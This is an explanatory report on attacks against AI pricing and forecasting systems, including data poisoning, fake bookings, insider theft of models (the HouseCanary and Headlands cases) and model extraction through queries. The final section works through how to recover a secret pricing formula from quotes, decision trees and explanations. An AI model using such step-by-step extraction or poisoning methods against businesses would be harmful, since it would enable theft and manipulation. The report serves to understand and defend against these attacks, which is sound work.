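# Security of AI pricing and forecasting systems: theft, data corruption, manipulation and costly failure

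## How pricing and forecasting systems work, and how they can be attacked

A pricing system is software that turns data and forecasts into prices, quotes, bids or trades, with little or no human review of each one. Online shops use such systems to set discounts, airlines and railways to decide how many cheap tickets to release, insurers to quote premiums, and trading firms to place orders. Most pricing systems contain a forecasting model, which predicts a future quantity, such as next week's demand, from past data. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some are learned from past data, and people set others by hand.

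An attacker can sometimes manipulate a pricing system without breaking into it. Its prices respond to what customers, rivals and suppliers do, so anyone who can place an order, view a page or submit a sales report has a small influence on what the next customer pays.

### One price, from data to retraining

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, manages prices for about 600,000 products at a time. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that recommends Zalando's discounts during sales events.

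The system first collects the forecasting model's inputs, which are the shoe's sales, stock and page views over the last ten days, its brand, its full price and a calendar of holidays and promotions. Customers generate many of these figures by shopping. Page views are the cheapest to fake, since a program that imitates a browser can produce them without buying anything. In other businesses, partner companies supply the data. The food company PepsiCo forecasts demand from retailers' records, and Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues (2026) report in *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* that these records had missing weeks, inconsistent promotion labels and prices that differed from those in the shops because of late system updates. These errors did not come from an attack, but a dishonest supplier could introduce false data in the same records, and the same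 automated check, which flags implausible combinations of price and volume, would be the defence.

Minor rules for preparing data can magnify the effect of a bad record. PepsiCo's system for base prices takes the highest price within an eight-week window as a product's regular price, and counts a week as a promotion if the price falls more than 5% below that. One falsely high entry could therefore make the ordinary weeks around it look like promotions, unless a check caught it.

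Zalando's model then forecasts the shoe's daily sales at each possible discount, under a built-in rule that a deeper discount can never lower predicted demand. Customers and rivals can influence the forecast only through the data. An employee or contractor with access can change the model itself, and so can an outsider who breaks in or who tampers with a software library that the company installs.

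An optimiser, a program that searches for the best option under given rules, then picks the discount with the highest value of long-term profit plus α times revenue, where management sets the weight α. It caps predicted sales at the available stock and allows for returns, tax and costs. Managers compare several proposals, each covering a whole assortment, by predicted profit, revenue and average discount. An absurd price on one shoe among hundreds of thousands would hardly change these figures. At PepsiCo, business users can change the optimiser's rules by editing a configuration file, without a developer, so an employee can alter prices without touching any model.

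Once the price is public, a rival can collect it and try to work out the rule behind it. The company records what customers buy, return or cancel, and these records become training data. PepsiCo retrains its promotion model every quarter and repeats the original validation checks each time. For base prices, it also uses the estimates from one training run as starting assumptions for the next, which prevents sudden jumps. A wrong estimate would presumably fade slowly for the same reason.

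*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a very simple form of the loop from sale to retraining. Each seller fits a straight-line demand model to the latest batch of sales, calculates the price that would maximise revenue under that model, and moves its price part of the way there. It repeats these steps with the next batch of sales.

Companies accept these risks because the systems increase profit. In 23 controlled tests across twelve countries, Birr and colleagues measured about 6% more profit with their system than with the earlier, partly manual method (95% interval 0.8% to 11%). They kept the system as decision support under human oversight and warned that a failure during a major sale could cause substantial losses.

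### What a wrong price costs

Suppose a shop sells one product, and daily demand is q = 100 − 2p, where p is the price. Each unit costs the shop 10. Daily profit is the margin times the quantity sold:

profit = (p − 10)(100 − 2p)

The best price is 30. The shop then sells 40 units at a margin of 20 and earns 800 a day.

The pricing system has to estimate the 100 and the 2 from past sales. If it gets the 2 right, its best price is a quarter of its estimate of the 100, plus 5. If it overestimates the 100 by 24%, at 124, it charges 36. Customers then buy 28 units at a margin of 26 each, and the shop earns 728, which is 9% less than it would have earned with the correct estimate.

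The loss is modest because the profit curve is flat near its top. If the price is 30 + e, where e is the error, profit is (20 + e)(40 − 2e) = 800 − 2e², so the loss grows with the square of the error. An error of 1 costs 2 a day, an error of 6 costs 72 and an error of 12 costs 288. Small errors are therefore hard to notice. Real demand is rarely a straight line, but any smooth profit curve with a rounded peak behaves in roughly this way near the peak.

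If the shop mistakenly sets a price of 1, an error of 29, it sells 98 units to its ordinary customers at a loss of 9 each. It loses 882 that day instead of earning 800. If bargain hunters spread the word and place another 10,000 orders, the shop loses a further 90,000, or about 112 days of normal profit.

Overpricing is a milder problem. Nobody buys above a price of 50, so the shop can lose at most the 800 it would otherwise have earned that day. Losses from underpricing can keep growing until the stock runs out or the shop cancels the orders. This is the basic reason for a price bound, a fixed limit enforced outside the model.

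Retraining on uncorrupted data corrects the mistake. At 36 the system predicted 52 sales and the shop made 28. If the system keeps the 2 and refits the other number to that day, it gets 28 + 2 × 36 = 100, and the price returns to 30. Partial steps, like those in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, reduce the loss. A shop that moves only halfway towards each new target goes from 30 to 33 after one bad batch, then to 31.5, 30.75 and so on. It loses 24 in all, against 72 for the shop that jumped straight to 36. However, it also responds more slowly when demand really has changed.

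### Classifying the attacks

Computer security usually starts from three properties. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system, and availability as readiness for correct service. For the shop, confidentiality covers its demand estimates and its unit cost. A rival who learned that the unit cost is 10 would know that the shop could not match a price below 10 without selling at a loss. Integrity fails when somebody changes the 100 to 124. Availability fails when the system cannot quote a price, which costs the shop 800 a day.

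A price of 36 looks ordinary, so it is harder to notice than an outage. It costs 72 a day, and by the twelfth day it has cost more than a full day's outage.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) build on these properties in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks written for NIST, the US standards agency. It treats predictive AI, which includes demand forecasting, separately from systems that generate text or images. It classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, parameters or code, and NIST groups these attacks as poisoning. Once the model is in use, an attacker may alter its inputs, which is known as evasion, or query it to learn about its parameters or training data.

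A second dimension is the attacker's goal, which may be to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Privacy here includes what traditional security calls confidentiality, so a rival who reconstructs the shop's parameters has compromised privacy even if no customer's details have leaked.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and the model's structure. A former employee of the shop, for example, could calculate that 24 false orders a day will push the price up by exactly 6. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and uses only the interfaces open to any user, for instance by placing orders and watching the price. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, as when a rival knows that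 the shop fits a straight line but does not know the numbers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

They also sort attacks by what the attacker can control. Most attacks need control of one thing, but a backdoor generally requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later inputs. The attacker poisons the model so that it behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Influencing both is difficult for many models, but a shop's customer may be able to do it by ordering twice, once before the model is retrained and once after.

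The NIST scheme leaves out attacks on the computers around the model, such as an employee copying the model file from a server. It also has no class for customers who exploit a pricing rule through ordinary shopping. For a pricing system, it helps to sort attacks by what changes and when.

| Kind of attack | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Nothing in the system; the thief gains the model, its code or data, or a working copy | Any time |
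| Data poisoning | Records in the training data | Before or during training |
| Input manipulation | What the finished model reads | While the model is in use |
| Gaming | The real behaviour of a customer or rival | While the model is in use |
| Unauthorised internal change | Parameters, code, rules or limits | Any time, through somebody's access |

Gaming and input manipulation are the easiest to confuse. A shopper who notices that prices fall on Sundays and waits until then to buy is only gaming the system, because the sales record is still accurate. A program that generates a thousand page views with no shopper behind them is manipulating the input, because the system receives evidence of interest that does not exist.

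Drift is a change in the world that makes a once accurate model inaccurate. It involves no attacker, so it belongs in none of these rows. If a new competitor opens and the shop's demand falls to 80 − 2p, the best price drops to 25, and a shop that still charges 30 earns 50 a day less than it could. In the shop's accounts, this looks much like the result of an attack.

### Fault, error and failure

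Accidents and attacks can do the same damage, so engineers need terms that cover both. Avižienis and colleagues define three linked terms. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

Suppose a clerk at the shop records 64 sales at a price of 30 when the true number was 40. This mistake is the fault. The system then refits its demand model and produces an estimate of 124, which is the error. The failure occurs when the system charges a customer 36. If a rival places false orders that produce the same 64, the error and the failure are the same, and only the fault differs. In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious external fault.

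An external fault can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one through. Here the vulnerability might be the lack of any check on a sudden 60% rise in sales. Adding a check would help against both the clerk's random slips and the rival, although a rival who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

This scheme distinguishes malice from intent. An employee who switches off a slow data check to meet a deadline acts deliberately but without malice, and still introduces a fault. The fault can also lie in the instructions. An optimiser told to maximise the shop's revenue will follow its specification exactly and charge 25, which earns a profit of 750 a day, 50 less than the shop could make.

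Many errors never reach a customer. If the shop retrains on corrected data overnight, the incorrect 124 disappears before any price depends on it. When an error spreads, it passes from one component to the next. A wrong forecast is a failure of the forecasting model and an external fault for the optimiser that receives it, so the optimiser may deliver a bad price even when it works correctly.

Avižienis and colleagues also grade failures by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. The two are similar in size in a minor failure, while in a catastrophic one the harm is orders of magnitude larger, or beyond comparison. By this standard the price of 36 is a minor failure, and the price of 1 becomes catastrophic once the 10,000 bargain hunters arrive, even though nobody is in physical danger. Sommerville, in *System Dependability*, counts lost business and additional costs among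 the consequences of system failure, with harm to people as the worst case. An automated pricing system can easily be business-critical, meaning that its failure would cost the business that uses it very large sums.

### A hard case: a rival's false bookings

Many airlines let customers hold a seat for a time before paying. In *When Features Gets Exploited*, Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues use data from the travel technology company Amadeus to describe how people abuse this. In May 2022, attackers began reserving seats on a single flight without paying, mostly for parties of six, and sent a new request each time a hold expired. When Amadeus capped bookings at four passengers, the attackers switched to parties of four and continued until two days before departure. The researchers don't identify the attackers, but they list weakening a competitor and moving dynamic prices among the usual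 motives for such attacks.

According to Firstpost's *Uber v Ola* (2016), a Reuters report, Uber sued its Indian ride-hailing rival Ola for $7.5 million, alleging that Ola had created about 94,000 fake accounts and used them to make more than 405,000 false bookings. Ola denied wrongdoing, and Reuters could not verify either side's claims. Uber complained of lost revenue, lost goodwill and drivers who quit, but false bookings like these would also inflate a demand forecast that counted them.

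Suppose a rival uses fake accounts to place 24 false bookings a day with the shop. Real customers still buy 40 units at a price of 30, but the system counts 64 and estimates the 100 as 124. It charges 36, and the shop earns 728. Only the figure the model has just read has changed, so at this point the attack is input manipulation. The fake accounts add customers to the data who do not exist. If the rival's staff had placed and cancelled the orders under their own names, the attack would be gaming, because the records would accurately describe what real people did.

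Holding seats or rooms without paying for them could raise or lower their price. Sato, in *Dynamic pricing with automated purchase-reservation algorithms*, models automated programs that hold airline seats or hotel rooms without buying them. The holds bring in no revenue, but they reduce the apparent stock, which temporarily raises the price. Chiapponi and colleagues describe attackers who keep cheap seats off the market until the airline cuts its price, and then buy. The direction depends on whether the pricing system responds more strongly to bookings, remaining stock or paid sales.

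If the false bookings enter the training data, they keep causing losses after the rival stops making them. Suppose the shop estimates the 100 as an average over the last ten days, and the rival made false bookings on all ten before stopping. On the first clean day, the estimate is still 124 and the loss is still 72. The loss shrinks as the false days drop out of the average, and it adds up to about 277 over ten days. The same bookings are now data poisoning, and the stored records contain a latent error, meaning one that is present but undetected.

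Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, describe how airlines and railways can suffer the same two harms without an attacker. A trade fair or a championship first makes the current forecast wrong, so the company offers the wrong number of seats at each fare. The unusual bookings can then contaminate the data used for later forecasts. The company therefore needs to detect unusual demand while bookings are still coming in, and clean the records after departure.

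Deleting cancelled bookings before retraining does not completely solve the second problem. While the false bookings stood, some real customers found no seat or a higher price and went elsewhere. Rennie and colleagues explain that forecasts need actual demand, which includes the requests a company turned away and cannot be observed directly. Once the false bookings are deleted, the records may therefore understate demand instead of overstating it.

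The researchers also simulated how correcting a forecast affects revenue. When real demand was 25% below the forecast, as it might be after a flood of false bookings, correcting the forecast raised revenue by about 7% on average under either of two common methods for limiting the number of cheap seats sold. When demand was 25% above the forecast, correcting it raised revenue by 7.4% under one method but lowered it by 4.2% under the other. The second method holds back too many seats for passengers who pay full fare, and the low forecast had offset this error. Because errors can offset each other in this way, steady revenue is weak evidence that the data are uncorrupted.

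A method for detecting abnormal bookings flagged 66 of 1,387 real booking records from the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. Public holidays and other known events accounted for 30 of these, but not the other 36. A company cannot tell from a booking curve alone whether an unlisted event or a hostile competitor caused the abnormality. It has to look at who made the bookings, as Uber said it did when it traced accounts to the neighbourhood of Ola's offices.

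## Theft of models, code and data by people with access

Employees, contractors and business partners often need access to a pricing system's models, code and data to do their work, and any of them can copy these without the owner's permission.

### What a thief can take

The parameters are the smallest item a thief could take. In the earlier example, a rival can predict the shop's price from three numbers (the 100, the 2 and the unit cost of 10).

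Source code is usually worth more than the parameters alone, because the thief can use it to refit them when demand changes. Dolmetsch (2025), in *Quant Firm's $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case*, reports that the trading firm Headlands Technologies spent more than $1 billion developing its code. The code might be worth less than that to a rival, which would still need capital and fast connections to exchanges.

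HouseCanary, an American company that estimates house values, built a price index from data on 20,000 zip codes. Its head of research, Chris Stroud, testified that the data was most valuable for speeding up the development of other models, according to the appeal opinion by Watkins (2020) in *Title Source, Inc. v. HouseCanary, Inc*. Stroud also spent two years compiling a 200-page "data dictionary", a list of the attributes that help determine a property's value. A rival could use such a list to decide which data to collect, even though it contains no prices or code.

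Records of failed experiments are useful for the same reason. Suppose the shop's analysts spent a week testing each of 50 possible variables and kept 5. A rival who obtained only the list of 45 failures would save 45 weeks of testing, and nothing in its finished model would show that it had used the list.

### Why a copy hurts the owner, and why it loses value

The owner of a stolen model still has the model, but no longer has it alone. Suppose a trading firm's model predicts that a share will rise by 12 cents, and every thousand shares bought pushes the price up by 1 cent. If the firm buys x thousand shares and everyone pays the raised price, its profit, in units of $10, is

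profit = x(12 − x)

The firm earns the most, $360, by buying 6,000 shares. If a thief trades on the same prediction and buys y thousand shares, the firm's profit falls to x(12 − x − y). When each side chooses its best quantity given the other's, both buy 4,000 shares and earn $160. The firm loses $200 but the thief gains only $160, because their combined buying pushes the price closer to its predicted level. If ten traders used the signal, each would earn about $12.

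Drift also makes a stolen copy less valuable. When demand falls, the owner can retrain the model on new sales and lower its price, while a rival in the same market with only the old parameters would keep charging too much. A thief with the code can also retrain the model, but needs new data. An intern at Amrock, the company that HouseCanary accuses of theft, noted in 2015 that Amrock would have to keep its databases in sync with HouseCanary's.

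### The legal test for a trade secret

Texas law, which governs the HouseCanary dispute, sets three conditions for a trade secret. People who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it easily by proper means. The information must have economic value because it is secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The shop's price of 30 is not a trade secret, since anyone can read it. Its unit cost of 10 probably qualifies if only a few employees know the figure and have agreed to keep it confidential.

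Fues and Giannelli (2019) report in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that 49 of the 50 states have adopted versions of the same model law, and that the federal definition is substantially the same.

The owner must also prove misappropriation. That can mean acquiring the secret by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. It can also mean using or disclosing the secret without consent, while knowing or having reason to know of a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. In Texas, reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to the method behind it) is a proper way to acquire a secret unless something, such as a contract, prohibits it.

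### HouseCanary v. Amrock

Amrock, formerly Title Source and now Rocket Close, arranges property appraisals and belongs to the same group as the lender Quicken Loans. In December 2013 it signed a nondisclosure agreement with HouseCanary that barred each company from reverse engineering the other's confidential information or building software from it. In January 2015 Amrock licensed an iPad app that HouseCanary was to build for Amrock's appraisers. An amendment that November added detailed valuation reports and set a flat fee, which Fues and Giannelli put at $5 million a year. It also barred Amrock from turning HouseCanary's data into a database or derivative products without written agreement.

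These products used HouseCanary's automated valuation models, which estimate what a house is worth. Amrock tested one of them against its own past appraisals and found it more accurate than the service Amrock was using.

Amrock repeatedly assured HouseCanary that it did not intend to build valuation models. Internal Amrock emails that Watkins recounts suggest that it did. In August 2015 an Amrock modeller, Ryan Yang, wrote that working out what data the company's own model needed was harder than he had expected. His supervisor suggested making a list from HouseCanary's data dictionary, and within two hours Yang sent a spreadsheet that listed the dictionary as a source. In December the supervisor proposed building models of valuation, similarity (how alike two properties are) and complexity (how hard a property is to appraise) once enough HouseCanary data had come in. Between January and May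 2016 Amrock downloaded 150,000 valuation reports.

At the end of March 2016, HouseCanary refused to sign an amendment that would have given Amrock its formulas and lifted the ban on reverse engineering. Amrock then requested reports on addresses such as "Billy's Nerf Gun". Each failed request lowered HouseCanary's hit rate, the share of properties it could value, and Amrock could terminate the contract if the rate fell too low. HouseCanary's chief executive concluded that someone at Amrock was inventing the addresses. If so, this was input manipulation intended to lower the hit rate rather than change a price.

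Amrock sued in April 2016, saying that HouseCanary had never delivered a working app, and HouseCanary countersued. In March 2018 a jury in San Antonio awarded HouseCanary $706.2 million. The award consisted of $201.6 million for misappropriated trade secrets, $33.8 million for fraud, and punitive damages of twice each amount. Interest and legal fees brought the judgment to nearly $740 million.

#### Amrock's defence

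Amrock said it had built its model independently, after ending the contract. The employee in charge, Claude Wang, testified that he had no experience with such models, and that he searched the published research and used only public data and Amrock's own appraisals. He listed the variables in a few minutes and finished in two months. Amrock's lawyers also said HouseCanary's expert had found none of the alleged secrets in the model, according to HousingWire's *Amrock ordered to pay $740 million to HouseCanary for trade secret theft*.

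After the verdict, former HouseCanary employees came forward to support Amrock. Courthouse News Service's *New Witnesses May Upset $740 Million Judgment* quotes one of them, Anthony Roveda, as saying that "there wasn't anything to steal". HouseCanary's lawyer replied that three weeks after Roveda signed his declaration, his startup had begun discussing business with Quicken Loans. The judge refused a new trial.

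Wang's speed may show that the variables were easy to find, and so the list was not secret, or that Amrock had a head start. Yang, who had worked with HouseCanary's data, gathered public data for the new model and also worked on its appraisal data. HouseCanary argued that relying on a secret to speed up one's own research counts as using it. By that definition, Amrock could have misused the secrets even if none of them remained in the finished model. The emails are strong evidence that Amrock used the data dictionary in 2015, but weaker evidence about the model Wang built in 2016.

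#### Reversal and retrial

A Texas appeals court reversed the verdict in June 2020. It found enough evidence that HouseCanary owned trade secrets, but faulted the jury instructions. These allowed jurors to find that Amrock had acquired the secrets by improper means, including bribery, espionage and breach of a duty to limit use. Nobody had presented evidence of bribery or espionage, and any breach of duty came after HouseCanary had willingly handed over its data, so Amrock could not have acquired the secrets through it. Because the jury might have relied on one of these invalid grounds, the court ordered a new trial on the trade secret claim. It also sent back the fraud claim because part of it duplicated the trade secret claim.

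In August the Fourth Court of Appeals withdrew that opinion and issued another. The new opinion, *Title Source, Inc. v. HouseCanary, Inc., Formerly Known as Canary Analytics, Inc* (2020), kept the reversal and let HouseCanary either accept the first jury's contract award or retry all its claims. Texas Lawbook put the contract claim at $201 million. HouseCanary got a retrial.

According to Bexar County District Court's *Charge of the Court* (2026), the second jury had to decide a narrower question, whether Amrock had used the secrets without consent when it knew or had reason to know of a duty to protect them. On 6 March 2026 the jurors answered yes for all five alleged secrets, which were the valuation models, the two scores, the data dictionary and the data compilation. They awarded $175 million, less than the amount of the contract claim that HouseCanary could have pursued without a retrial.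 According to Hoodline's *Bexar County Jury Smacks Rocket Unit With $175M HouseCanary Win* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report, the jurors also wrote in punitive damages, but the judge removed them because the jurors were not unanimous.

HouseCanary has not yet collected the award. It defaulted on a $30 million loan and filed for bankruptcy protection on 22 September 2026, the day a creditor had planned to auction its assets. Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary files for bankruptcy as it chases a $260m payday* (2026) reports that the company estimates interest and costs could bring the award above $260 million. Two days after the filing, Williams (2026) quoted Amrock's successor in *HouseCanary Files for Bankruptcy, Court Approves Requested Relief* as saying that the court had not entered a judgment and that the successor would appeal any adverse one.

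### Employees who take trading code

In January 2025 US prosecutors charged Richard Ho, a former Headlands trader, with theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Ho secretly started a trading firm in 2021 and used his access to Headlands' code to build the new firm's systems, according to Investment Executive's *Quant trader accused of stealing code*. Ho pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said at a September 2025 hearing that Ho had written the code himself and that the government had produced only 61 snippets (Lee, 2026, in *Extra*).

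Ho's lawyers also argued that he could not defend himself without knowing exactly which secrets he was accused of stealing. A judge let the charge stand in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed* (2026) reports. In November Ho denied to a jury that he had used any secret recipe at his new venture, according to Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*.

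Proving in court that a secret was stolen may require describing it in enough detail to reveal it. Prosecutors in Ho's case proposed closing the courtroom for parts of the trial. HouseCanary showed some of its exhibits in open court and only afterwards had 13 documents sealed. Amrock argued that this carelessness showed HouseCanary had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. The appeals court disagreed in its June 2020 opinion because the disclosure came more than a year after the alleged theft.

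In an older case, Yihao Pu admitted taking data from the investment firm Citadel and, before that, high-frequency trading code from Tradeworx. He received a three-year prison sentence (Dissent, 2015, *Ex-Citadel employee sentenced to three years for data theft*).

A recent conviction outside pricing brought a lighter sentence. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

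### Which defences would have helped

Giving each person only the access their job requires is the most promising defence against theft of the kind alleged against Ho, since a firm can let traders run a model without letting them read all its code. It offers less protection against the people who write the code. HouseCanary could have supplied finished reports and withheld the data behind them, although Amrock had made clear that it wanted the data as well. Fues and Giannelli recommend that a company receiving a partner's confidential data keep the people who see it from working on a competing product. Amrock would have had a much better legal defence if it had kept Yang away from either HouseCanary's data or its own models.

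Logging bulk copying works only if somebody acts on the log. HouseCanary's system recorded the requester and address for every valuation report, so the company could have noticed 150,000 downloads in a few months. If it had required each request to match a real appraisal order, it might have stopped much of the collection. That many reports could also help a rival imitate a model from its outputs alone, which is called model extraction. The log could not have caught the use of the data dictionary, which HouseCanary had sent. An alarm set off by large transfers would also miss someone who copied 61 snippets over several months.

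Encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop or in an intercepted file. It probably would not have prevented any of these thefts, proven or alleged, because employees and licensees can normally decrypt the material they use.

HouseCanary's contracts did not stop Amrock either, but they allowed HouseCanary to sue. They banned reverse engineering, which would otherwise have been a lawful way to learn its trade secrets, and the appeals court treated them as evidence that HouseCanary had taken reasonable measures to protect those secrets. A small company may not survive long enough to benefit from such terms, so it should limit what it hands over, even under a strict contract.

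### A hard case: the employee who remembers

Suppose an analyst leaves the shop for a rival and takes no files, but remembers which 5 of the 50 variables predict sales. This may be misappropriation even though no log shows a copy. The Texas definition of a trade secret covers intangible information, however it is stored, and both HouseCanary juries accepted that a list of variables can qualify.

Whether the shop has a claim depends largely on which variables the analyst reuses. The analyst can freely use recent sales, stock and page views, since Zalando has published that its own model uses all three. If a variable is an obscure measure that the shop found after months of testing, and the analyst agreed to keep such findings confidential, the shop has a reasonable claim. Courts generally let people take their ordinary skill and experience to a new job, though the line between skill and secret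 is often unclear. A good sense of what to test first counts as skill.

The shop would struggle to prove its claim because a remembered list leaves no evidence like the spreadsheet HouseCanary had, which named its data dictionary as a source. The analyst could also say that the work was original, as Ho says about his code.

Even a successful claim might recover little money. Fues and Giannelli describe a dispute over a light sensor in which an appeals court held that protection ended once the defendant could have recreated the design by lawful reverse engineering. That eliminated more than 90% of the damages for the misappropriation. By the same reasoning, if the rival could have found the five variables in a year of its own tests, the shop lost roughly one year's advantage.

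## Copying a pricing model by querying it

Model extraction is model theft that uses only the answers a model gives to queries. A rival with no insider or contract can still send queries, for example by filling in an online quote form for a parcel that does not exist. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses the term more broadly to include side-channel attacks, which require more than a quote form because they exploit information that leaks from the hardware or software a model runs on.

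### An accurate model and a faithful copy

A thief may want a model that predicts the market well, or one that produces the same outputs as the victim's, errors included. If the system of the shop in the earlier example estimates the 100 in its demand formula as 124, it charges 36 instead of 30. A model that sets the price at 30 is better than the shop's, but it is a poor copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also notes that a copy can predict true outcomes better than the original and still match it badly.

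A rival that sells the same product at the same cost and wants to set its own best price would prefer a copy that gives the correct price of 30. A rival that wants to undercut the shop by 1 needs a copy that gives the shop's actual price of 36, because otherwise it would charge 29 instead of 35 and earn 6 less on every sale. An attacker who plans to feed the system false inputs also needs a copy that reproduces its errors, in order to test those inputs on the copy first.

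*BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on stealing decision trees, distinguishes three goals a thief might have. The first is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same or nearly the same answer as the original to any input. The second is a high-fidelity copy, which agrees with the original on most inputs. The third, task accuracy extraction, only requires a copy that matches or exceeds the original's accuracy. This is easier because the thief does not need to reproduce the original's mistakes. Most experiments report fidelity, measured as the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree.

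### A delivery price in three quotes

Suppose a courier charges 5 plus 0.8 per kilometre plus 1.2 per kilogram, and keeps the formula secret. A rival who guesses that the formula is linear asks for three quotes.

| Distance | Weight | Quote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 kg | 14.2 |
| 20 km | 1 kg | 22.2 |
| 10 km | 2 kg | 15.4 |

Adding 10 km raises the quote by 8, so the distance rate is 0.8 per kilometre. Adding 1 kg raises it by 1.2, which is the weight rate. The first quote was for 1 kg over 10 km, so subtracting 8 and 1.2 from it leaves the base charge of 5. A fourth quote, for 10 kg over 50 km, tests the inferred formula. It should be 57, and any other price means that the real formula has another term, such as a surcharge for heavy parcels.

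Rounding quotes to whole units barely helps the courier. The three quotes become 14, 22 and 15, so the rival would estimate the weight rate as 1, but it can remove most of the error by spacing its queries further apart. A 1 kg parcel costs 6 to send next door (0 km) and 86 to send 100 km. Rounding changes each quote by at most 0.5, so the difference of 80 is off by at most 1, and the distance rate must be between 0.79 and 0.81.

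The rival can do better by searching for the distance at which the rounded quote jumps from 6 to 7. The jump happens at 0.375 km, where the exact price is 6.5. Each quote halves the stretch of road in which the jump can lie, so ten extra quotes narrow a kilometre down to about a metre. The rival then has an almost exact price again.

### The attacks of 2016

Tramèr and colleagues used similar arithmetic against the machine learning services of Amazon and BigML, which let customers train models and query them over the internet. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts.

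They started with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer accepts a quote. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees the probability P can calculate the total, which equals ln(P / (1 − P)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough. The courier's formula has two inputs, so it takes three queries. The researchers' yes-or-no models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. The number of queries needed does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

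Decision trees need another method, because a tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same answer. The researchers' path-finding attack starts from a random input and changes one value at a time. For example, if the answer for a size of 50 stays the same between 40 and 60 and changes outside that range, the tree must split at 40 and at 60. The attack finds each split by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, then tries an input just beyond the split to explore the next leaf. Where a service accepted incomplete inputs, the researchers could start at the top of the tree and work down, usually with far fewer queries.

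Making a copy that matched an Amazon or BigML model on every tested input took between 278 and 4,013 queries. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits from 64 input values took 650 queries, because the model had 65 unknown parameters for each of the ten digits.

The test closest to pricing used regression trees, which predict a number instead of a category. The researchers copied a tree trained on Bitcoin prices, with 7 inputs and 155 leaves. They needed 7,390 queries when they could leave some inputs blank and 31,956 when they had to fill in every input. An online form that shows a provisional price before the customer has finished helps an attacker in the same way.

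When a service returned only a category and no probability, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. A seller of goods cannot withhold its pricing model's numerical output in this way, because customers have to see the price.

### Research since 2025

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ensembles, which combine many models, and suspected that these would be harder to copy. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* how to make an exact copy of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Their attack needs a service that provides counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would have changed the answer. For example, an insurer might tell a driver who covers 15,000 km a year that the cheaper band starts at 12,000 km. A rival could learn the boundary from that one reply, whereas finding it to the nearest kilometre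 by repeatedly halving the range would take about 14 queries.

The attacker asks for the nearest change in the model's output from the middle of the range of possible inputs, splits the range at the value received, and repeats this in each part until no part contains a change. The copy is provably identical to the original. For single decision trees, the attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. In the worst case, though, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of splits on each input, so ten splits on each of three inputs could require on the order of 1,000 queries. The theory also covers boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, but the experiments did not include them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, lists an attack on boosted trees in a computer security setting,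 where counterfactuals worked better than predictions alone.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, object that real services rarely offer the kind of explanation this method needs, which is the nearest change within a region the attacker chooses. They tested whether a service protects itself by withholding more common explanations. LIME, a popular tool, reports which inputs mattered most and the range in which each input lay. An earlier attack used both to choose its next queries. Across six data sets and five types of model, the ranking of inputs gave no systematic advantage, but the edges of the ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points for models with continuous inputs.

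By default, however, those edges are quartiles of the service's background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. The researchers' own attack calculated them this way, without requesting explanations. On continuous inputs, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than the earlier attack's when the service withheld the edges, and 7.0 points higher when the service supplied them. The attacker needed some realistic data, could see the model's output probabilities and knew the type of model. An established insurer attacking another insurer would probably have the data.

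Explanations reveal more when the model is simple. *SoK* notes that for a linear model, a single explanation of how the answer responds to each input reveals every weight. An itemised delivery quote has the same effect. If the courier lists 5 for the base, 8 for 10 km and 1.2 for 1 kg, the rival can work out the pricing formula from one quote instead of three.

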